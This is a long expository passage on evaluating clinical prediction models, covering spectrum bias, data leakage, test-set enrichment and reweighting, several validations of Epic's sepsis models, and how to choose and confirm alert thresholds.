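Selection can also make a model look worse. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested AI models on 50 scans that its creators chose for their difficulty, and they acknowledge that this introduces spectrum bias. A low score on such a set is weak evidence of how a model performs on routine scans. In the 2006 analysis, the diagnostic odds ratio was half as high when researchers chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than by their symptoms. One possible reason is that patients with obvious disease go straight to treatment, and those who are very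 unlikely to have it never get tested.

### Test cases that overlap with the training data

A model can also do well in a test because its developers have already used the test cases to build it. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for assessing medical prediction models, defines data leakage as accidentally including development data in the evaluation, which typically makes the results too optimistic.

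Data leakage easily happens when one person contributes several records. A brain scan consists of many slices, and a random split puts some of a patient's slices in the training data and others in the test set. The model can then classify the test slices by recognizing the patient, from scanner noise or the position of the head, rather than the disease. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* reports accuracy of 94% with a split by slice and 66% on the same dataset with a split by person.

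*Limits of Predicting Colorectal Cancer PDX Engraftment* covers 1,007 attempts to grow pieces of patients' tumours in mice. The researchers tried to predict which implants would grow. The AUC was 0.68 when they split the attempts at random, but 0.55, hardly better than guessing, when they kept all of a patient's attempts together in either the training or the test data. Attempts with the same tumour share all of its characteristics and tend to have the same result, so with a random split the model could learn a test case's result from the training data.

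Overlap can also enter through public datasets that many teams reuse. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images of tissue slides. SlideChat's developers noticed that a popular test set overlapped with their training data, so they removed the affected cases and reported 60.1% on the rest. Developers of several later models, including WSI-LLaVA and CPath-Omni, reported results on the full test set as external validation, meaning a test on data from a different place or period than the training data. According to the audit, every case in the full test set overlapped with the later models' training data.

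### Traces of the answer

Sometimes the test cases are new to the model, but its inputs reveal the answer. An antibiotic order may reveal the answer to a model that predicts sepsis, because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. This problem has come up with models from Epic, a hospital software company.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, found a less obvious way for test cases to get into the data a program relies on. They studied programs that help diagnose rare diseases by comparing a patient's symptoms with a public database of disease profiles. Researchers usually test these programs on patients from published case reports. But the database's curators add symptoms from the same reports to the profiles, so a program may be comparing a patient with a profile based partly on that patient.

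Ahmed and colleagues followed 991 patients through successive releases of the database. They scored each diagnosis by where the correct disease ranked, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average score rose from 0.26 in the last release before the patient's own case report entered the database to 0.84 in the first release after. When they deleted everything that cited the report from the later release, the score fell to 0.05. Adding unrelated papers from the same period had almost no effect.

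The drop to 0.05 somewhat overstates how much the score depends on the patient's published report, because the deletion also removed symptoms that other papers supported. When Ahmed and colleagues counted only symptoms found solely in the patient's report, the report still added 0.37 to the score, about half of the main estimate of 0.79. They object to presenting the score as evidence that a program can diagnose patients nobody has written about yet, but not to a doctor using the full database today, since its knowledge is real.

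### How common leakage is, and how much it matters

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their broad definition of leakage includes test sets that don't come from the population the paper makes claims about. By May 2024, their running list (*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Princeton University) had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also corrected the errors in four papers on predicting civil wars and found that complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression, a decades-old method.

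Two studies directly measured how much leakage inflates results, which counts of affected papers don't show. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared correct and leaky versions of the same procedure on 2,047 datasets. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) made 600 such comparisons on eight datasets.

| Mistake | Average increase in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the inputs using all the data, test cases included | about 0 (both studies) |
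| Choosing the most predictive inputs using all the data | 0.019 (Sharma) |
| Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data | 0.015 (Sharma) |
| Replacing each category with its share of positives, using all the data | 0.024 (Sharma) |
| Trying several models on the test data and reporting the best | 0.040 (Roth) |

The most serious mistakes let the answers for the test cases influence the model or the choice of model. Suppose a model replaces each postcode with the share of positives among its residents. If a postcode has only two residents in the data and one is a test case, that case's own answer counts for half of the share. Sharma found that this kind of leak raised scores by an average of 0.059 with about two cases per category and 0.006 with fifty. Rescaling before the split, the mistake that textbooks stress most, hardly matters.

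Roth found a negligible effect on ordinary datasets but an increase of 0.018 on datasets with many inputs relative to the number of cases. Sharma had added at least 150 meaningless inputs to every dataset, which explains why the two studies seem to disagree about choosing inputs.

Neither study covers the worst cases, because both mostly used tables in which each row is independent. The splits by slice and by tumour attempt raised results by far more. These differences also affect how to read reviews that count mistakes. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* (2026) found that 25 studies (62.5%) chose inputs or filled in missing values before splitting the data. Filling in missing values made almost no difference in Sharma's tests, so some of those 25 results may be nearly right.

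*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) is more encouraging, rating 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. But its reviewers relied on the methods described in the papers, and papers can leave out evidence of leakage. The papers on the later tissue-slide models, for example, did not mention the overlap that the auditors found by comparing case identifiers.

### Assembling a representative test set

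The first step is to write down which cases the product will be used on, in what setting and at what moment. "Adults arriving at an emergency department with chest pain, before any blood test" rules out a healthy employee's ECG, while "patients with and without heart attacks" could include it.

The testers then take every case that fits the description, in order of arrival, between two dates fixed in advance. This method, called consecutive sampling, prevents anyone from choosing cases by how they look. The dates should come after the period that supplied the training data, and no person should appear in both sets. If the product will be sold to hospitals that contributed no training data, the test cases should come from such hospitals too. Cabitza and colleagues recommend treating reported figures as upper bounds when there has been no rigorous external validation.

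Some exclusions are unavoidable, so the testers should report how many cases they excluded for each reason. Suppose 10,400 cases fit the description, and the testers removed 250 for unreadable images and 150 for a missing diagnosis, leaving the example classifier's 10,000. Readers can then calculate how much the exclusions could have affected the results. If 5% of the 400 excluded cases were positive and B would have misclassified all 400, including them would lower sensitivity from 70% to 67% and precision from 42% to 29%. The exclusions could therefore have changed precision much more than sensitivity.

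### Enriched test sets and how to reweight them

Consecutive sampling requires a lot of labeling when positives are rare. If one case in a thousand is positive, a team has to label about 500,000 cases to find 500 positives, and each label may need a specialist's time. An enriched test set, which deliberately includes a higher share of positives, is a legitimate solution if the testers disclose the enrichment and correct for it. Half of the men in the prostate biopsy protocol's test set died of prostate cancer, and the protocol discloses that this share is far higher than in ordinary clinical populations.

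The correction weights each case by one divided by its chance of selection. The balanced version of the example test set includes every positive, so each has a weight of 1. Each negative had a 500 in 9,500 chance of selection, so it has a weight of 19. The 25 false alarms at B then count as 475, and precision is 350 / (350 + 475) = 42%, as in the full set.

If the testers know only the real prevalence, they can calculate precision from sensitivity and specificity:

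precision = prevalence × sensitivity / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

For B this gives 12% at a prevalence of 1%, 42% at 5% and 61% at 10%. Cabitza and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of credible prevalence rates, because buyers' populations differ.

Scores from a model trained or recalibrated on the balanced set need a similar correction. Dividing the odds by 19 is enough here. Band 3's score of 0.57 has odds of 1.33, which become 0.07, matching the original score of 0.066.

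Reweighting also magnifies chance variation. At C, the balanced set contains about 5 false alarms, each with a weight of 19. The estimated precision would be 78% if the sample contained 3 false alarms and 57% if it contained 8. In the full set, where C raises 95 false alarms, a few more or fewer would barely change the estimate.

Sampling by score is often better. The team could label all 825 cases that B flags and a random tenth of the other 9,175, which takes about 1,743 labels instead of 10,000. Precision at B would be the same as on the full set. The unflagged sample would contain about 15 of the 150 missed positives, each with a weight of 10. If chance made that count four higher or lower, the estimated sensitivity could be as low as 65% or as high as 76%. A team that needs a tighter estimate should label more of the unflagged cases.

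Weighting by class corrects the proportions of positives and negatives, but it can't correct spectrum bias, because it relies on the positives in the test set resembling those in real use. If the testers have recorded the type or severity of each case, they can reweight by that as well. With the sensitivities that Gaelzer and colleagues found, a test set in which 90% of the heart attacks were STEMI would show a sensitivity of about 91%. For a hospital where a third of them are STEMI, the same model's expected sensitivity is about 75%. If the test set contains no NSTEMI cases, reweighting can't make up for them, and the testers will have to collect some.

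## Defining a case and a correct answer: the Epic sepsis models

Every figure for the example classifier is based on each case having one score and one correct answer. Hospital warning systems score the same patient many times a day, and doctors can disagree about whether a patient had the condition and when it began. Testers have to decide what counts as a case, which cases are positive, and how soon after an alert the condition must appear for the alert to be correct.

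Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but no single test shows whether a patient has it. Epic Systems, whose medical-records software is used in many American hospitals, offers a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100, usually every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals were using version 2, released in 2022, by August 2025, and that more than 100 healthcare organizations still used version 1.

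### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1, based on three sites. In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 0.63. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, report that the team found 33% sensitivity, 83% specificity and 12% precision at a threshold of 6. Of every 1,000 hospitalizations, about 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged about 181, including only 22 of the 66.

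Epic replied that the team had chosen a bad threshold. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, according to the company, a threshold that low would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

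The complaint about the threshold is partly fair, since 6 is only one point on the curve. But 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold would have missed even more septic patients than the two-thirds missed at 6. The choice of threshold also can't explain the drop in AUC to 0.63, because AUC doesn't depend on it.

The 183 septic patients whom the staff had missed are a better argument. The model raised alerts in about 6,900 hospitalizations, or 38 for each of these patients. If the other alerts were useless, the precision was 2.6%, and using the model was worthwhile only if missing one of these patients is at least 37 times as bad as a false alarm. Some hospitals might accept that ratio for a disease as deadly as sepsis. This calculation counts only septic patients whom the staff had missed as positives, and they are much rarer than septic patients overall.

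### Which patients had sepsis, and when it began

The two sides also disagreed about the correct answers. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the dispute to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's medical centre. Epic had counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh objected that Epic's model had learned to predict the cases doctors noticed, at the moment they noticed them, although doctors miss some cases. He didn't think Epic had miscalculated.

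Under Epic's label, a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized is a negative. If the model flags that patient, the alert counts as a false alarm, even though it is the most valuable alert the model could give.

Timing matters because version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so its score could reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis instead of the disease. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), a study of five Colorado hospitals with an Epic employee among its authors, found an AUC of 0.73 using billing codes to identify cases. But the score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a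 later Michigan study in which version 1's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers kept only the scores from before treatment began.

The overall evidence on version 1 is similar but mixed. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering 11 groups of patients and 922,754 hospitalizations, and got an AUC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. Individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. AUCs were higher in tests that used diagnosis codes, at 0.73 in Colorado and 0.83 in a 2023 study that Dutta and colleagues cite. But those tests took place in other hospitals, so the higher AUCs can't be attributed to the label alone. When Wong and colleagues ran version 1 alongside version 2 in four health systems, using a clinical definition, version 1's AUC ranged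 from 0.65 to 0.84.

Precision is even harder to compare. It was 44% in Colorado and 12% in Michigan, but 18% of the Colorado hospitalizations involved sepsis, compared with 7% in Michigan. At Michigan's prevalence, Colorado's sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 19%.

A label based on a clinical definition also depends on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, which requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected when staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody treated is labeled negative. Where alerts are live, an alert may also prompt the orders that make the patient a positive, and the alert then counts as correct partly because it was sent. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and found that sepsis rates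 at their sites did not change after version 2 was introduced, which is some reassurance.

### How long an alert has to come true

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, where version 1 was live with a threshold of 6. Staff received an alert in 7,183 visits. Sepsis occurred in 5,433 visits, and 2,253 of them had an alert. In about half of those 2,253 visits, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

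| An alert is correct if sepsis begins | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| at any time in the visit, even before the alert | 2,253 / 5,433 = 41% | 31% |
| at any time after the alert | about 1,127 / 5,433 = 21% | 16% |
| within six hours after the alert, with other alerted sepsis patients counted as negatives | 550 / 3,730 = 15% | 8% |
| within six hours after the alert, with all sepsis patients counted as positives | 550 / 5,433 = 10% | 8% |

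All four rows come from the same alerts. Ostermayer and colleagues report the 41% and the 15% as sensitivities, and the other two rows follow from their counts. The 15% is more favorable to the model than it appears, because it counts 1,703 septic patients who had an alert at the wrong time as people without sepsis. These patients therefore add to the false alarms but not to the misses.

None of these rows is wrong, but few doctors would have a use for the 41%, because a doctor who already knows that the patient has sepsis gains nothing from the alert.

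### Version 2 in four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays), of which 3.3% involved sepsis. Each site had first tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare sites, the researchers found the score at each one that gave 60% sensitivity per encounter. The model made a prediction every 15 minutes, and they evaluated each prediction separately, counting one above that score as correct only if sepsis began within the next four hours.

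| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median stay, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC per prediction, 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Precision per prediction, 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
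| Flagged predictions per correct one | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

Version 2 has a precision of 25% per encounter, which is clearly better than version 1's 7% to 14% on the same patients at the same sensitivity. But a hospital may find that only one alert in 25 is correct, rather than the one in four it would expect from the precision per encounter. A patient who stays above the threshold for a day produces 96 flagged predictions, and at most 16 of them fall in the four hours before sepsis begins.

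Lengthening the window raises precision but lowers AUC per prediction. Precision was 3% to 5% with a 12-hour window and 13% to 26% when sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. AUC fell from 0.75–0.86 at four hours to 0.72–0.83 for the whole stay. A long window makes many early alerts count as correct, but it also labels as positive the hours when the patient showed no sign of illness, which the model scores low. A supplier could therefore make both metrics look better by reporting precision for a long window and AUC for a short one.

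Wong and colleagues say that a hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. If the hospital silences nothing, it would have to manage more alerts per patient caught, because their figure is the number of flagged predictions per correct prediction, and one septic patient can supply up to 48 correct predictions in 12 hours.

### Why one hospital's threshold fails at another

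The score threshold that caught 60% of septic encounters was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed many more septic patients with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. Epic's suggested starting threshold for version 2 is 25, which would give less than 60% sensitivity at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

One reason is that the scores aren't probabilities. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk, and tuning the model separately at each site can shift the scale further. The patients also differ between sites. Michigan and Oregon are each a single large referral hospital with complicated patients, and most of their sepsis cases began after the patient had left the emergency department. At Emory, 72% began in the emergency department, where sepsis seems to be easier to predict.

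Short stays also inflate the AUC. The two systems where the median encounter lasted about five hours had the highest AUCs. Data from Dutta and colleagues suggest this is because patients who go home with minor problems, such as a sprained wrist, are easy to identify as not having sepsis. They tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The AUC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, while the AUPRC hardly differed, at 0.24 and 0.26.

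The precision of a given threshold may change even within one institution. Patel and colleagues point out that version 1 at a threshold of 6 had a precision of 12% in the 2021 Michigan study and 8% in the later one, although the AUCs were similar (0.63 and 0.62). Sepsis was less common in the later study (4.9% of hospitalizations, compared with 6.6%). Each hospital therefore has to set the threshold using data from its own patients.

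### The patients without a blood count

Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour of care if the results of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, aren't back yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, so they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that first hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of septic encounters, depending on the site.

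| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septic encounters excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity as reported | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity if the excluded count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The exclusion is defensible for measuring early warning, because nobody can give much warning of a condition that is present within an hour of arrival. Staff may also recognize many of these patients without help. But a manager who reads "60% sensitivity" will probably think the model catches 60% of the hospital's septic patients, and at Michigan the true figure is 42%. Part of the difference between sites comes from how fast the hospital draws blood and the laboratory reports the result, not from the model.

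### Why a patient's highest score inflates AUC

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated version 2 of the Epic sepsis model in two ways. Both evaluations used the same 31,951 hospitalizations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. The model ran silently, so its alerts couldn't influence clinicians. With one score per hospitalization, the AUC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 there were six false alerts for every true one. With every hour counted separately, the AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

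The calculation per hospitalization used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score during the whole stay for everyone else. This favours the model in several ways.

1. One high score is enough. Eight hours contain 32 predictions, and if 31 of them are low and one is high, the patient counts as high.
2. Earlier false alarms disappear. If a patient sets off alerts for two days and develops sepsis on the fourth, the alerts from the first two days count neither for nor against the model.
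3. The tester uses information that no nurse has. Nobody can pick out the eight hours before onset until the onset has happened.
4. Patients without sepsis often leave quickly. Their median stay at Tufts was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had fewer chances to get a high score by accident.

A model that knows nothing shows how much the number of chances matters. Suppose every score is a random number, and compare a septic patient with n scores and another patient with m scores. The highest of all n + m scores is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it belongs to the septic patient is

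n / (n + m).

If the septic patient has 32 scores and the other patient has 19 (about 4.7 hours' worth), the chance that the septic patient has the highest score is 32/51, or 0.63. A useless model would therefore get an AUC of 0.63 on pairs like this. The effect is smaller with real scores, because a patient's score usually changes little in 15 minutes, and some septic patients fell ill too soon after arrival to have 32 scores.

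The error can also go the other way. If the patient without sepsis stays for a whole day and has 96 scores, the formula gives a chance of 32/128, or 0.25. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of error in a test of a different sepsis model on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. Patients without sepsis tended to have longer records than septic patients had before onset. The researchers gave each patient without sepsis an imaginary onset time, borrowed from a septic patient, and ignored all later scores, which raised the AUC for highest scores by 0.08. An AUC based on highest scores therefore depends on how long patients stay, and it can't be compared between hospitals without such matching.

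### Muted alerts

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for a few hours to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting after each alert, the AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, muted the alerts that would have come just before onset.

Muting did not change the scores, so the model was no worse at ranking patients. AUC is also an odd measure of a muted system, because muting requires a threshold and AUC is meant not to depend on one. The share of septic patients who had a visible alert in time would have been more informative. Muting is still a problem, though, because a nurse who dismisses an alert at noon may not see the one at six.

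Muting reduces interruptions. In Berlin, at a threshold with 80% sensitivity, Do and colleagues' model raised 0.55 alarms an hour for patients without sepsis, or about 13 a day. Four hours of muting cut this to 0.14 an hour, or about three a day. Wong and colleagues also found far fewer alerts with eight hours of muting, but precision stayed low.

### Why two studies of version 2 disagree

Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 per prediction, and Tuttle and colleagues found 0.62. The time windows were similar, at 4 and 12 hours in one study and 8 in the other, so two other differences between the studies probably explain more of the gap.

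One difference is how the studies combined predictions from different times. Wong and colleagues report a single AUC for all of a site's predictions. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUC for each hour after admission, starting at the second, and averaged them. Because new arrivals are at higher risk, a model can get a higher single AUC by giving them higher scores. Suppose every patient's score is 2 in the first few hours and 1 afterwards. Out of 10,000 predictions, 1,000 come from the first few hours, and 40 of these precede sepsis. The other 9,000 come later, and 10 of these precede sepsis. The AUC for all 10,000 is 0.85, although patients at the same point in their stays all have the same score and the AUC within each period is 0.5.

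Real scores contain some of this information. At Tufts, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, and 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival. Whether this should count toward the model's accuracy depends on who uses the model. It should partly count for a hospital-wide response team, which has to choose between new arrivals and patients on their fifth day, but it doesn't help a ward nurse whose patients all arrived days ago.

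The other difference is local tuning. The sites in Wong and colleagues' study had all tuned the model on their own patients, while Tufts used Epic's general version. Tuttle and colleagues expect tuning would have improved their results, and Dutta and colleagues, with a locally trained model, found an AUC of 0.84 per prediction with an eight-hour window. But the untuned model's AUC per hospitalization at Tufts, 0.86, was well within the range of the tuned models' AUCs, so tuning is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Running both calculations on one hospital's data, with and without tuning, would show how much each contributes.

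### Three definitions of sepsis, one set of scores

Dutta and colleagues kept the model, the patients and the scores the same and changed only the definition of sepsis. They had trained the model on the Sepsis-3 definition. Medicare uses the SEP-1 definition to report on hospital quality, and the CDC uses the Adult Sepsis Event definition to track sepsis across the population.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
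|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUC per encounter | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC per encounter | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

More than twice as many patients count as septic under Sepsis-3 as under SEP-1. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model performed best on Sepsis-3. That is true of precision, as measured by AUPRC, but the model ranked patients best on SEP-1, as measured by AUC. Part of Sepsis-3's advantage in precision comes from its larger number of positives.

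The definitions also set the onset of sepsis at different times. Under Sepsis-3, onset is the time of the first culture or antibiotic. Under SEP-1, it is when the patient has organ damage together with abnormal vital signs or blood results. A model can seem to give more warning because the definition puts the onset later.

Dutta and colleagues also checked whether version 2 depends on doctors' suspicions as version 1 did. Under Sepsis-3, removing all scores after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but removing those after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they moved the onset back to the earliest of any of these orders. Version 2 seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than version 1, but how much less varies with which order is used to mark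 suspicion.

The right definition depends on the buyer's purpose. A hospital that wants to improve its Medicare quality figures should test against SEP-1. One that wants to treat patients sooner needs a label for patients who would benefit from earlier treatment, which none of the three definitions quite provides. Having doctors review a sample of charts, including those of patients who were never treated for sepsis, would come closer, but it would take a lot of the doctors' time.

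### Choosing the unit that the user experiences

Precision and sensitivity (recall) can use different units. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, about a warning system for intensive care, is a good example. Its 2019 evaluation defines precision as the share of alarms that correctly predict an episode of circulatory failure in the next eight hours, and recall as the share of episodes that at least one alarm precedes. These units suit the people affected, since staff deal with alarms while patients have episodes. The system silences repeat alarms for 30 minutes, and the evaluation counts only the alarms that remain.

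*Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) uses the same pair of measures and reports the share of episodes caught at a fixed, high alarm precision. It also describes measuring the time between the first alarm and the episode, since an alarm one minute before an episode comes too late to help.

For a sepsis product, the units depend on what staff do with the output.

| What staff do | Precision | Sensitivity |
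|---|---|---|
| Respond to each pop-up | share of visible alerts that sepsis follows within the window | share of sepsis cases with a visible alert early enough to act on |
| Keep a watchlist for the whole stay | share of listed patients who later develop sepsis | share of septic patients on the list before onset |
| Review the highest-scoring patients at the start of each shift | share of reviewed patients who develop sepsis during the shift | share of the shift's sepsis cases among the reviewed patients |

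Wong and colleagues' per-encounter figures are the relevant ones for the watchlist. Over the whole stay, they found one correct prediction for every four to eight patients flagged, and they suggest that this could be good enough for adding patients to a list. The same product could still be unbearable if it showed its predictions as pop-ups.

Suppose the example classifier's 10,000 cases are hospital stays, 500 of them with sepsis, and threshold B flags 825 stays, including 350 of the 500. Precision per stay is 42%. Suppose also that each flagged septic patient sets off four alerts, one of them at a useful time, and each of the other 475 flagged patients sets off three. Nurses then see 2,825 alerts, of which 350 are useful, so precision per alert is 12%. Showing only the first alert for each patient would reduce the number of alerts to 825. But if that first alert came too early to be useful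 for 105 of the 350 septic patients, precision would be 30% and sensitivity would drop from 70% to 49%.

Where staff can't respond to every alert, the metric should count septic patients who get a response. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, using data from a sepsis warning system in eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. Their simulation allows for staff who ignore some alerts, patients who get attention without an alert, and a limit on how many patients staff can see. When each prediction model used its own best threshold, one with an AUC of 0.806 got care to up to 22.8% more of the patients who needed it than one with an AUC of 0.826. Commonly used thresholds achieved up to 40% less than the best threshold. To repeat the simulation, a hospital would need to know how often its nurses act on an alert and how many patients they can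 see in a shift. It can measure both by running the prediction model on one ward for a few weeks.

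## Setting the threshold and confirming it on fresh data

A hospital can also run a trial on one ward for a few weeks to check whether its threshold suits its patients. It can't copy another hospital's threshold, because the Epic score cutoff that caught 60% of septic patients ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems. In a sound procedure, the team picks a threshold on one set of labelled cases, freezes it, measures its errors on cases not used to choose it, confirms the result where staff will use the product, and measures again after every update to the model.

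### Four rules for picking a threshold

A team that knows its cost ratio r can calculate the threshold. Teams that don't know r usually set the threshold to catch a required share of the positives, set it as low as they can while keeping the false positive rate under a cap, or work down the ranking until the reviewers run out of time.

For the example classifier, an r of 5, a cap of 5% on the false positive rate and a capacity of 825 reviews all lead to B, while a required sensitivity of 90% leads to A. Suppose the product then moves to a population in which 1% of cases are positive instead of 5%. Each band still holds the same share of the positives and the same share of the negatives, and the team recalibrates the scores. Per 10,000 cases, the rules now give these results:

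| Rule | 5% positive | 1% positive | Total cost at 1%, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost at r = 5 | B: 350 of 500 found, 475 false alarms | C: 40 of 100 found, 99 false alarms | 399 |
| Sensitivity of at least 90% | A: 450 found, 1,900 false alarms | A: 90 found, 1,980 false alarms | 2,030 |
| False positive rate of at most 5% | B: 350 found, 475 false alarms | B: 70 found, 495 false alarms | 645 |
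| 825 reviews | B: 350 found, 475 false alarms | B and 260 cases from band 3: about 73 found, 752 false alarms | about 885 |

Flagging nobody would cost 500, so the three rules that ignore costs are now worse than having no product. The cost rule moves to C because a case in band 2 has only a 7% chance of being positive in the new population, below the 16.7% threshold.

The other rules remain popular because they need less information. A required sensitivity needs only labelled positives, and a cap on false positives needs only labelled negatives, which are easy to collect when positives are rare. A workload limit needs no labels, and none of these rules needs calibrated scores. A team can reasonably start from one of them if it then works out how many false alarms it is accepting for each extra positive it detects, at the prevalence where it will use the product.

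### What a demand for 90% sensitivity commits a buyer to

Van Calster and colleagues warned that the same minimum sensitivity can mean different trade-offs in different places. For the example classifier, moving from B to A to reach 90% sensitivity adds 14 false alarms for each extra positive detected at a prevalence of 5%, but 74 at 1% and only 0.75 at 50%, as in a specialist clinic. A buyer who insists on 90% everywhere is therefore treating a miss as 74 times as bad as a false alarm where prevalence is 1%, but as less bad than a false alarm where it is 50%.

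A demand that a model find 90% of cases can also be too lax. Wynants and colleagues tested the ovarian tumour model ADNEX on women of whom 41% had cancer. It found 93% of the cancers at a threshold of 20% and 88% at a threshold of 31%. Requiring 90% would put the threshold between these values, which treats a missed cancer as only two to four times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Their own estimates of how harmful each error is led to a threshold of 6%, at which the model found 98% of the cancers. Requiring only 90% would miss about five times as many.

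*Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) describes models that use data from the first four hours of an emergency visit to predict whether a child will develop sepsis within 48 hours. The best model had an AUC of 0.94. For sepsis, the positive likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the false positive rate) was between 4.67 and 6.18. At 90% sensitivity, a ratio in that range would mean false alarms for 15% to 19% of the children without sepsis.

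That performance is harder to accept when the condition is rare. In the two American children's emergency departments covered by *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), 0.34% of recent visits involved sepsis. At that rate, 10,000 visits include 34 children with sepsis. The model would find about 31 of them and raise between 1,450 and 1,920 false alarms, or 47 to 63 for each child it found. A hospital might accept this if an alarm only prompts a nurse to check the child again. It would be much harder to defend if every alarm led to blood tests and antibiotics.

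### Why the cases used for tuning give too good a figure

Suppose a team has 50 positive cases and sets the threshold at the 45th-highest score among them. Sensitivity on those cases is 90% because the team chose the threshold to produce that number, so it is not an independent measurement of the model's sensitivity.

The 50 scores divide the scale into 51 gaps, including those above the highest score and below the lowest. A new positive is equally likely to fall into any of them, and 45 of the 51 are above the threshold, so the expected sensitivity on new cases is 45/51, or 88.2%. With 500 positives and a threshold at the 450th-highest score, it is 450/501, or 89.8%.

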